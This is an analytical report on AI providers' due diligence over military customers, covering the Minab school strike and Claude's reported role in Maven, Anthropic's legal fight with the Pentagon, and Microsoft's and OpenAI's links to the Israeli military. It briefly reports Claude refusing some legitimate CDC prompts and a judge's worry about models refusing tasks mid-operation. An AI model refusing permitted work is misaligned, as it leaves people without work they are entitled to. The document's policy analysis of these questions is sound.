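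That morning, between 10:23 and 10:45 local time, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* collects much of the reporting. The New York Times described the missile as an American-made Tomahawk, and a researcher from the investigative group Bellingcat identified Tomahawk parts at the scene. A representative of Iranian teachers' unions said the school had already closed because of the attacks and staff were trying to evacuate the building.

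Reports of the death toll differ. The BBC reported that Iranian authorities gave a figure of 168 in early March, and The New Republic attributes the same number to Amnesty International. An Iranian prosecutor gave what he called a final toll of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The Next Web cites Amnesty for a toll of more than 150, including at least 120 children, which fits the prosecutor's count better. The prosecutor's figure looks more reliable because it is itemised. As of June, the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

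It is well established that Claude was part of Maven and that Central Command used Maven in this campaign, but Claude's role is less certain. Inc.'s *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026), citing The Washington Post, says that Claude powered Maven, which was reportedly locating targets in real time. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, says Maven used prompts and workflows "built using Anthropic's Claude code". That could mean that Claude itself processed intelligence, or that programmers used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of the platform.

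Nine days before the strike, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems. If a large language model was used on the target list, it was probably Claude. But Maven also contains other AI tools, and there is no public evidence that Claude processed any information about the school. It is also not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether the mistake came from old data, software or an officer.

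A provider can't find out how its model was used by asking the model. The journalist Shane Harris told an audience in Amsterdam that he had asked Claude how it felt about selecting targets. Claude replied that it found this "genuinely troubling" and referred to more than 170 children killed at a school in Tehran, but both the city and the number were wrong. The copy of Claude that answers the public has no record of what a separate copy did on a military network, so its reply is not evidence about the strike.

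### Can a provider say that its limits were kept?

In June, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the Minab strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said of Claude's role, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies. He said the principle was that a human makes the final decision, and he thought it "was obeyed here".

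The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether the military followed the principle. I think this is mostly right, though Amodei said only that he thought the principle was obeyed, and he could have based that on the Pentagon's rules or on how Maven normally works. He could also properly say that Anthropic's policy permits AI-assisted targeting if a human decides. But Anthropic had no way to check whether a human did decide in this case.

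A provider in this position may prefer to say that it has no evidence of a violation. How much this tells us depends on how likely the provider was to hear of one. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that an end user has broken its rules. If it would learn of 90% of violations and has heard nothing, it can lower its estimate to about 2%. If it would learn of just 5%, it should lower its estimate only to about 19%.

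Even confirmation that a person made the decision would settle little about Minab, because Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons allowed an officer to approve a target within seconds. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to approve an AI system's recommendations will eventually rubber-stamp them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up Project Maven, made a similar point about speed at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

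### Why is visibility so limited?

Official secrecy is the most obvious reason. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information, and passing it on can be a crime.

Armies also don't want suppliers to have access to the systems they are fighting with. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, justified the supply chain designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Axios reported in April that Anthropic had told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". The California court found that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. By then the government had backed away from the claim.

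Anthropic's lack of access is a serious obstacle to due diligence, but it was also one of the company's best defences in court. A provider that insisted on being able to watch or stop classified use would give the Pentagon a reason to distrust it.

The government has objected even to a provider asking how its model was used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, apparently a reference to the call to Palantir about the Maduro raid. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing, the government's lawyer argued that no company executive has any business questioning how and why the military uses its technology. He added that the prime contractor had grown concerned about "the mere asking".

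In August, Judge Rita Lin rejected the idea that a supplier's "probing questions" make it a potential enemy of the country. Her ruling should protect a provider from being blacklisted for asking such questions, at least under the statute in that case, but Anthropic's challenge to a second designation was before the Washington court. The Pentagon can still choose a supplier that asks less, and an integrator that wants to keep its contract may also prefer one.

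Privacy is a better argument against monitoring than either of these. Police prompts contain the names of victims, informants and people who turn out to be innocent. If the provider kept the prompts, a private company would hold a second copy of very sensitive information, giving hackers and foreign spies another target. Monitoring could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Law firms and hospitals also have confidentiality duties, which is why many of them wanted zero data retention long before the debate over Maven.

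### Would reading everything be enough?

Even with full access, a provider would have difficulty finding prohibited requests. In an invented example, a platform sends 10 million requests in a month, and 1,000 of them are prohibited. An automated filter catches 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It produces 900 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 4,200 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and the filter would still miss 100 prohibited requests.

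The provider can do much better by looking for patterns in each officer's flags. Suppose the 10 million requests came from 10,000 officers who made 1,000 each, and 20 of those officers made all the prohibited requests, 50 each. An ordinary officer would have about five false flags that month, while each of the 20 would have about 50 flags in total, so reviewers could find them in an afternoon.

Comparing officers requires stored logs and a separate identity for each officer. The provider has no stored logs under zero data retention, and it can't tell officers apart if the integrator uses a single shared account. False alarms also cluster in certain units, because a unit that investigates bomb-making will look suspicious all the time. A more serious weakness is that the comparison only finds officers who behave differently from their colleagues, so it would miss a ministry that orders its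 whole staff to track protesters.

A detection rate of 90% is also optimistic for this sort of abuse. A provider can often recognise a request for a cyberattack from its wording, but a request to summarise a man's movements reads the same whether he is a murder suspect or a journalist.

### What could replace direct monitoring?

Aggregate usage reports are the least intrusive substitute. The integrator reports only totals, such as how many targets the platform nominated each day, how many officers reviewed them and what share they rejected. If officers approved 99.9% of nominations in under a minute each, the provider would have good reason to doubt the human review, without learning about any operation. Central Command's count of targets struck in Iran became public within weeks, which weakens the argument armies may make that such figures are secret. Totals can show that use has grown or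 changed, but not whether a particular target was a school.

A customer can also certify in writing that it has kept to the limits. Arms exporters have long asked for similar promises about who will use a weapon. Certification takes little effort, and an official who has to sign may make some enquiries first. But an agency that is breaking the rules has little reason to admit it, so the certificate's reliability depends on the checks behind it. The provider should ask what the signatory examined, and treat a refusal to sign as more informative than a signature.

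Security-cleared employees could see things that the provider's management can't. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting but still had no direct visibility into how the department used Claude. Clearance makes a company eligible to receive secrets, but the agency decides which ones to share. A cleared engineer who sees a problem may be unable to describe it to an uncleared chief executive, but could raise it with the agency's own inspectors. Having engineers help run the platform also involves the provider more closely in how the platform is used, and what those engineers know could count against the company in a complicity case.

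Independent auditors have less of a conflict of interest. A cleared auditor can read the logs and tell the provider only whether the end user kept to the limits. But the auditor has to know where to look. On the invented platform, one request in 10,000 is prohibited, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. An auditor would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. It makes more sense to start from the harm, tracing what the platform contributed to every strike that reportedly killed civilians or every arrest that a court found unlawful.

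A provider could also rely on the integrator to report serious incidents, but the record of public reporting is discouraging. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes.

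Investor filings differ from a private duty to notify a supplier. Companies only have to include what matters financially, and the study did not look at contracts. Still, it suggests that companies mostly disclose risks that could cost them money, so a notification clause should define an incident by the harm to people rather than to the integrator. The clause won't help if the integrator can't see the consequences either. In Minab, journalists and human rights groups worked out what happened from satellite images, missile fragments and photographs of graves.

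The last substitute is to train the model to refuse certain requests. This works even when the provider can see nothing, because the refusals are part of the model. But the model usually lacks information about who is asking or what will happen next. An integrator can split a prohibited task into harmless-looking pieces, and someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

Refusals also stop legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The court saw no sign of malice or negligence, but government lawyers cited the episode as an example of what they feared in combat. They also worried that Anthropic could add an undisclosed restriction to any new version.

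A provider can meet this objection by telling the customer what its model will refuse and letting the customer test those refusals before deployment, as the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model. Refusals suit uses that a model can recognise from the request, such as an instruction to fire a weapon with no human involved. They do little to stop an officer from looking up a journalist's address on a platform built for address searches, because the request looks like ordinary use.

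### What duty to monitor is left?

Under Principle 20 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies have a duty to track whether their measures work, using numerical and descriptive indicators as well as feedback. The principle doesn't require them to read their customers' data, so a provider can meet the duty without seeing any prompts if it has other evidence that its limits work.

A provider can reasonably argue that it has no duty to do the impossible, such as getting live access to an army's network. The argument is weaker as a reason for having no evidence at all, because the provider usually agreed to the arrangement that keeps it from seeing how its model is used. Before it signs, it can ask for usage totals, an auditor and separate accounts for each agency. If it signs without any of these for a platform that nominates targets, it has chosen not to be able to track the model's most dangerous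 use, and it should count that as a risk of the sale.

The amount of evidence a provider needs depends on how severe the harm could be. For a tool that translates manuals, an annual certificate and an address for complaints might be enough. For target nomination, I think the minimum is regular totals from the integrator and an auditor who can examine individual strikes. Certificates and built-in refusals can add to these but can't replace them, since neither would show that officers had stopped checking the targets.

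Outside reports matter more when the provider can see less of how its model is used. The provider can follow news coverage, court cases and the work of human rights groups in every country where it knows the platform is in use, and give people a way to contact it directly. When the provider receives a credible report, it should ask the integrator a specific question and record the answer or the refusal to answer. The question should be narrow enough that someone with a security clearance can answer it without revealing an operation.

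Under Principle 21, a company whose work carries severe risks should also report publicly on how it deals with them, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. The principle allows for legitimate commercial confidentiality, which would let a provider keep its contracts private but would not let it imply that it has checked something it can't.

After Minab, this would have meant asking Palantir whether Claude had processed any information about the school, and whether a named officer had reviewed the target. In his published remarks, Amodei doesn't mention whether Anthropic asked. Palantir might well have refused to answer, or the Pentagon might have forbidden it to do so. Anthropic could then have said publicly that it had asked and received no answer, and that it did not know whether its limit had been kept.

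## What happened when Microsoft investigated its own military customer?

Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, but only after journalists' reporting showed it what to investigate. It was much better placed than Anthropic to find out how an army used its technology, because it had a direct contract with Israel's Ministry of Defense and ran many of the servers involved. Even so, its first inquiry found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's rules.

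### What did the first leaks show?

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described commercial records from Israel's defense ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The magazine investigated the records with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. One was Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets for air strikes. The ministry had also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of support from Microsoft engineers between October 2023 and June 2024.

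The Israeli army started buying OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, two months before the Hamas attack of October 7 and the war in Gaza. Its use of GPT-4 then rose 20-fold. During the first year of the war, GPT-4 made up about a quarter of the AI services that Israel's defense ministry bought from Microsoft, and translation made up about half.

In February, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the attack. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. +972 Magazine had reported a 64-fold rise in AI use by March 2024. The two usage figures may measure different things, since the magazine compared monthly totals and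 the Associated Press described a spike. Neither shows how much the army used, because use can multiply quickly from a small starting amount.

The Associated Press also cited an Israeli intelligence officer who said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could cross-check with its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though the article doesn't identify the translation software. The military replied that Arabic speakers are supposed to check translations, and that AI tools had often helped it minimise civilian casualties.

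Microsoft gave its first full public answer on May 15, 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm. It found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The review did not cover software on the ministry's own servers or the government cloud, which other companies supply. These exclusions may have been important because about a third of the purchases in the leaked records were for systems cut off from the internet.

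### The store of phone calls

On August 6, 2025, the same three outlets published a more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It isn't clear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

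Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's cloud archive had helped plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it would find "the excuse" in the archive. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

The arrangement went back to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, specially protected area within Azure. Microsoft said that this work was about cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source suggested that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have worked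 out what the data was: "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out." The source said the executives were not supposed to learn exactly what it was, but the unit told them that it consisted of audio files and that the unit's own servers were full.

In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German due diligence laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The ministry may have overestimated their reach, since those laws barely cover what customers do with a product, but it had recognised a human rights problem three years before Microsoft acknowledged one.

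After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces) on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services.

Microsoft opened a second inquiry on August 15. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report. It had disabled certain subscriptions of a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity.

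The suspension came seven weeks after the article. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after publication, and that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. The suspension therefore ended Microsoft's part in the project but probably not the surveillance.

### What can business records prove?

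The law firm Covington & Burling ran the second inquiry with help from technical consultants. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. According to Microsoft's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, nobody opened the ministry's files.

Microsoft's reason was customer privacy, and it is a fairly good one. If the reports were right, these files were recordings of Palestinians' private calls, so investigators who listened to them would have invaded those people's privacy again.

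Business records can still prove a lot. Invoices show which unit bought which service, when, and in which country the data was stored. Project records show which engineers did the work. Emails can show what those engineers thought they were building, which helps establish whether Microsoft contributed to an abuse or was only linked to it. The recordings themselves would help much less with that question.

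Microsoft's records can't show what the customer stored. A bill for 11,500 terabytes looks the same whether the data is phone calls, drone footage or backups. The records also can't link a particular call to an arrest or an air strike, because that step happened inside the army. Emails have gaps too, because an employee who knew a secret project's purpose might have had good reason not to write it down.

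Business records are also better for confirming a specific allegation than for discovering an abuse. The first inquiry used documents and interviews but found nothing. The second found supporting evidence within six weeks, once journalists had named the unit, the type of data and the countries where it was stored. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

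Microsoft suspended the services on the evidence it had, without needing to prove what was in the files, and gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use had complied with the terms. This is a sensible way to handle the privacy problem, because the customer can read its own files and the supplier can ask it to explain them. Microsoft hasn't said how the ministry responded.

Microsoft has published little about what the inquiry found. In June 2026, it said only that Covington's factual findings "remain the same" as in September, when they concerned storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. It did not say what its employees had known about the recordings or who had approved the separate area in Azure. It also neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 statement that it had no evidence of harm to people in Gaza. The inquiry could not have settled whether such harm occurred,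 because it never looked at how the army used the data.

### Would the new measures have prevented it?

Microsoft announced changes in five areas along with the summary. Two of them are about staff and overlap, so they are best taken together.

Microsoft is improving its human rights checks before signing national security contracts. In 2021 an Israeli military intelligence unit wanted a protected area for up to 70% of its data, some of it top secret. A competent reviewer would have asked what data needed so much room and whom it was about. Reviewers could catch a similar request under the new process if it also covers changes to existing accounts, since Microsoft had supplied the Israeli military for decades. Microsoft hasn't published the criteria or said who can refuse a sale.

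Microsoft will review how it manages employees who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head stepped down in May 2026, several managers in its governance division reportedly left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management. The June summary does not mention the investigation of the subsidiary or these management changes.

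Clearer guidance would help employees who are unsure what they may report, but not those whom Israeli secrecy law bars from reporting anything. Microsoft says it will keep obeying such laws. It could adopt a stricter rule and refuse any project whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know, but it has not announced such a rule.

Microsoft will hold periodic reviews of its policies, and how it applies them, when a project changes or events intervene. This addresses perhaps the most avoidable failure, which was the delay in investigating. The army's monthly use of Azure's AI services rose sevenfold in October 2023, at the start of a war, and Microsoft could see the increase in its own billing. The inquiries it has described took place in 2025, after complaints from employees and the press. Microsoft now plans to "reexamine triggers for added due diligence", but hasn't disclosed what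 the triggers will be. If a war or a sudden jump in use had automatically started a review, Microsoft would have looked at this customer more than a year earlier.

**Staff guidance and reporting.** Employees will get more training on acceptable use, and they can already report concerns anonymously through Trusted Technology Review. But employees had already warned Microsoft openly. One engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May 2025 to protest the war, and employees had been asking for an audit of the company's Israeli contracts. A reporting channel doesn't help much if the company already hears the concerns and doesn't act on them. It might be more useful to people who worked on the Unit 8200 project. Microsoft sources were among the 11 people who spoke to the journalists, and some might have used an internal channel if they had trusted it.

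All five areas are internal. Microsoft plans to include updates in its annual human rights report, but it has not promised that an outsider will check whether the measures work.

### What did the critics want?

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and three other groups wrote to Microsoft the day after the suspension. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), they called the decision a positive step but wanted Microsoft to re-examine every contract with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch argued that Microsoft had ample reason to do heightened due diligence because the occupation had lasted so long and the United Nations and others had warned for years about technology companies' role. By that argument, Microsoft should already have been doing such checks when it made the 2021 arrangement, two years before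 the war in Gaza.

Microsoft said it would reply at the end of October. The groups were still waiting the following spring, according to Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which listed nine questions and requested answers by May 15, 2026. The June summary partly answers some of them, but it does not cover what business Microsoft still has with Unit 8200, whether it has carried out heightened due diligence on its Israeli contracts, or how it would help provide a remedy for Palestinians. Microsoft also has not said publicly whether it thinks it contributed to an abuse.

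Other groups took a legal approach. On December 2, 2025, the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025) warned Nadella and Smith that Microsoft and its executives could face civil and criminal liability for aiding genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Israel denies committing these crimes. The notice argued that Microsoft had suspended services to one unit but not to dozens of others. Microsoft did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited it to. The notice doesn't start a lawsuit, but it makes it harder for Microsoft to claim later that it did not know about the allegations, which could matter under the legal tests for complicity.

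The same week, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's data protection regulator, The Irish Times reported in *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). The council's complaint, made with the campaign group Ekō, alleged that Microsoft had helped remove the recordings from EU servers in a way that frustrated any investigation, according to the Irish Examiner. Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the effectiveness of its own inquiries. The regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint, and it appears not to have issued a decision since.

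Microsoft would have found it hard to block the transfer, because a cloud customer normally has a right to take its data back, and a government would object strongly if a foreign company kept its intelligence files. But once the data had gone, European regulators could no longer examine it on Microsoft's servers. A contract term requiring both sides to preserve relevant records would at least have given Microsoft grounds to object to the transfer.

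In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights due diligence worked, according to The National. On December 7, 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent a second warning. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) called on Microsoft to publish its full factual findings, as the groups say it had promised, and to open an independent investigation into all its contracts with the Israeli government.

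Two other groups petitioned the Dutch data protection authority that day about Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that Palestinians must use the app to request permits to work, get medical care or visit family, and that it allegedly runs partly on Microsoft's Dutch servers. Customer privacy is a weaker excuse here than it was for the phone calls, because the app's purpose is public and Microsoft could assess its effect on Palestinians' rights without opening any files.

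The critics are right that the inquiry was narrow. Covington tested one newspaper's allegations about one unit, while Microsoft still supplies the ministry with AI services, including translation, the kind of service that the Associated Press connected with targeting. Their case is weaker when they infer from the growth in the army's use of Azure that Microsoft played a substantial role in the assault on Gaza. A 64-fold rise during a war is a very good reason to investigate a customer, but it doesn't show what the customer did.

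### What could OpenAI have known or done?

OpenAI's models reached the Israeli military through Microsoft, so OpenAI was in much the same position as a provider behind an integrator.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the ministry | Direct | None, according to OpenAI |
| Terms that applied to the ministry | Microsoft's own | Probably only Microsoft's |
| Evidence within reach | Invoices, emails and its own engineers | Whatever Microsoft agreed to report |
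| Inquiry | Two, with brief published results | None made public |

When +972 Magazine asked what OpenAI knew about the army's use of its products, a spokesperson said only, "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF." That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out a direct link to harm. OpenAI told the Associated Press the same thing and added that, under its usage policies, customers should not use its products to develop weapons or harm people.

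Those policies probably did not bind the Israeli army. Like the Pentagon, it got the models through Azure. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites a Microsoft spokesperson who confirmed that the US government's access was subject to Microsoft's terms. The Israeli army started buying GPT-4 about five months before OpenAI lifted its ban on military use in January 2024.

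OpenAI may not have known about this customer before the leaks. Its agreement with Microsoft is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft had to report who was buying the models. But OpenAI could have foreseen the general risk, since Microsoft is a major defence contractor. When OpenAI dropped the ban, two experts interviewed by The Intercept (2024) pointed to its close partnership with Microsoft, which was reselling OpenAI's software. OpenAI could have asked for the right to approve military customers, or for its ban to apply to sales through Azure, though it's unclear whether Microsoft, its largest investor, would have agreed.

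After January 2025, OpenAI could learn from the press who the customer was, which model it had bought and roughly how fast its use had grown. But neither the press reports nor the documents specified what the army did with GPT-4. It could have used the model to summarise intercepted calls or to draft purchase orders, so it isn't possible to say whether OpenAI's product was directly linked to any harm. The reports were still credible enough that OpenAI should have asked Microsoft, but it has not said publicly that it did. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether the AI services it disabled in September 2025 included OpenAI's models.

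If OpenAI had asked Microsoft in June 2025 whether the Israeli military was misusing its models, Microsoft would presumably have repeated its May finding of no evidence of harm or of any breach. It might have given that answer in good faith, but within four months it had to suspend services to the same customer. OpenAI would have learned more by asking for facts that Microsoft could look up in its own accounts, such as which units were buying GPT-4, how much they used each month, and whether any of it ran on systems cut off from the internet.

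## What leverage does a provider have, and when should it withdraw?

Under the commentary to Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, a provider that learns of an abuse by an end user should try to change the end user's conduct, and consider ending the relationship if it can't. Changing that conduct takes leverage, which a provider behind an integrator may not have. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best public test so far. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, and within about seven months the Pentagon had replaced Claude.

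### The rule in Principle 19

The rule is meant for a company that is only linked to an abuse. A company that contributes to one has to stop its own contribution first. If a provider's engineers have tuned a model to find protest organisers, the provider should not keep supplying that model while it negotiates.

A company linked to a harm should use whatever leverage it has to prevent or reduce it. If it has too little, the United Nations text suggests gaining more by offering training or other incentives, or by working with other companies. If the company still can't prevent or reduce the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. If it stays, it must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

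The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change. According to the commentary, leaving is also harder when a relationship is "crucial", meaning it provides something essential to the business that has no reasonable alternative source. A manufacturer's relationship with its only cobalt supplier fits this definition. An army mostly brings a provider revenue, so the provider would struggle to call a defence contract crucial by this definition, however large the contract is.

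SOMO's *Should I stay or should I go* (2016) points out that the OECD Guidelines call disengagement a "last resort", whereas the UN text refers only to ending the relationship. The two are close in practice, because the OECD lets a company leave without trying anything else if the harm is severe enough or no other measure is feasible. The OECD generally prefers that the company stay if there is a realistic prospect of improvement.

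The OECD's AI guidance treats temporary suspension as an option between staying in a business relationship and leaving it. A provider can also withhold the updates, support or servers that a system needs, or warn that it may leave. It should set a high bar for switching a harmful system back on, with thorough testing that ideally involves outsiders. If a provider can't leave, the OECD recommends that it keep monitoring the relationship and reconsider whether to stay when circumstances change.

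Neither text sets deadlines, so a provider has to choose its own. Suppose a court finds that, on the invented platform shared by a border police force and an army, the police have used watchlist matching to detain journalists. The provider is only linked to the detentions. It could give the integrator ten days to explain, suspend watchlist matching for the police if the answer is poor, and end their access if nothing has changed after three months. If credible evidence showed that the army was striking nominated targets without reviewing them, the provider should instead suspend target nomination immediately, if it can.

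### Where does leverage come from?

A provider's leverage over an integrator is mostly commercial. The integrator wants early access to new models, engineers who can fix problems, and a licence that won't be withdrawn in the middle of a contract. The provider can make any of these conditional on better safeguards. This leverage is much weaker if the integrator can easily switch to another model. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said people who build applications on its platform choose their own models, and that the ability to switch has driven its commercial growth. That ability also weakens model providers' leverage over Palantir.

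A provider's main leverage over the state is a model that is better than the alternatives, or so embedded that replacing it is slow. The provider can also publicise a dispute, go to court or lobby the legislature. But a government can find other suppliers, and it can punish a company in ways that an ordinary customer can't. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both kinds of pressure when he met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would have a veto over it. He also threatened to blacklist the company.

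The delivery route determines which technical measures the provider has left.

| Route | What the provider can withhold | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own interface | A function, an account or all access | Immediately |
| Commercial cloud marketplace | Access, usually with the cloud host's help, and new models | Within days, if the host cooperates |
| Government or classified cloud | New models and engineering support | Over months, as the old model falls behind |
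| Customer's own servers | New models, support and licence renewal | Over months, or when the licence ends |
| Downloadable weights | Future releases, and the licence if the user has broken it | Slowly, if at all |

Anthropic was in the third position on the Pentagon's classified systems. Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so each upgrade replaces the whole model. Withholding the next model might eventually persuade an army to change its practices, but it would not stop a strike planned for the next day.

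### What happened after Anthropic refused?

A little over an hour after President Trump's February 27 order to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Trump's order also quickly affected Anthropic's indirect sales. Internal State Department instructions were to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

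On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
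|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government | April 8: three judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

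Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. She noted that the Pentagon's Emil Michael kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court was much more deferential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.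 Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, so Katsas may have meant that a model could refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it.

Thayer (2026), who works at a think tank sympathetic to the administration, made the government's case in more general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, as Lin agreed it could, but a weaker reason to stop the original supplier from selling to everyone else.

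Under the two courts' separate rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. MeriTalk described much the same position after the April order, reporting that contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

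The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than to ban it. In June it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a Korean account of the BBC's story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems and removal ran about two months late. The department reportedly said in September that it had already stopped, so the delay may have been shorter.

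On October 11, Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational impact. He said the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir has an interest in saying this, since it sells a platform on which customers can swap models, and nobody has published a comparison of Maven's performance before and after the change. Still, the military evidently kept the platform running without Claude.

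### Did the refusal achieve anything?

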